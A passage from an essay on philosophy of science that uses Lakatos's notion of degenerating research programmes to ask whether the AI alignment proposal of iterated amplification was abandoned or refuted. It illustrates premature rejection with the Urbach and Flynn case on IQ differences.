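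This view is the hardest to argue with, but that is also its weakness, because a claim that no result ever bears on can stay "untested" for ever. Lakatos counted a programme that stops making new predictions as degenerating. He also used "rejection" to mean deciding to stop working on a programme. In that sense, most researchers had rejected iterated amplification before o1 appeared, though they had not refuted it. A supporter can answer that the experiment was hard to run in 2018 because models were too weak to help anyone judge a difficult question, and that this has only recently changed.

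Lakatos's own followers have ruled too early. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, classed environmental explanations of differences in IQ scores between groups as a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn showed that later generations had scored far higher than earlier ones in the same populations. Heredity could not explain the rise, and the environmental programme took the lead.
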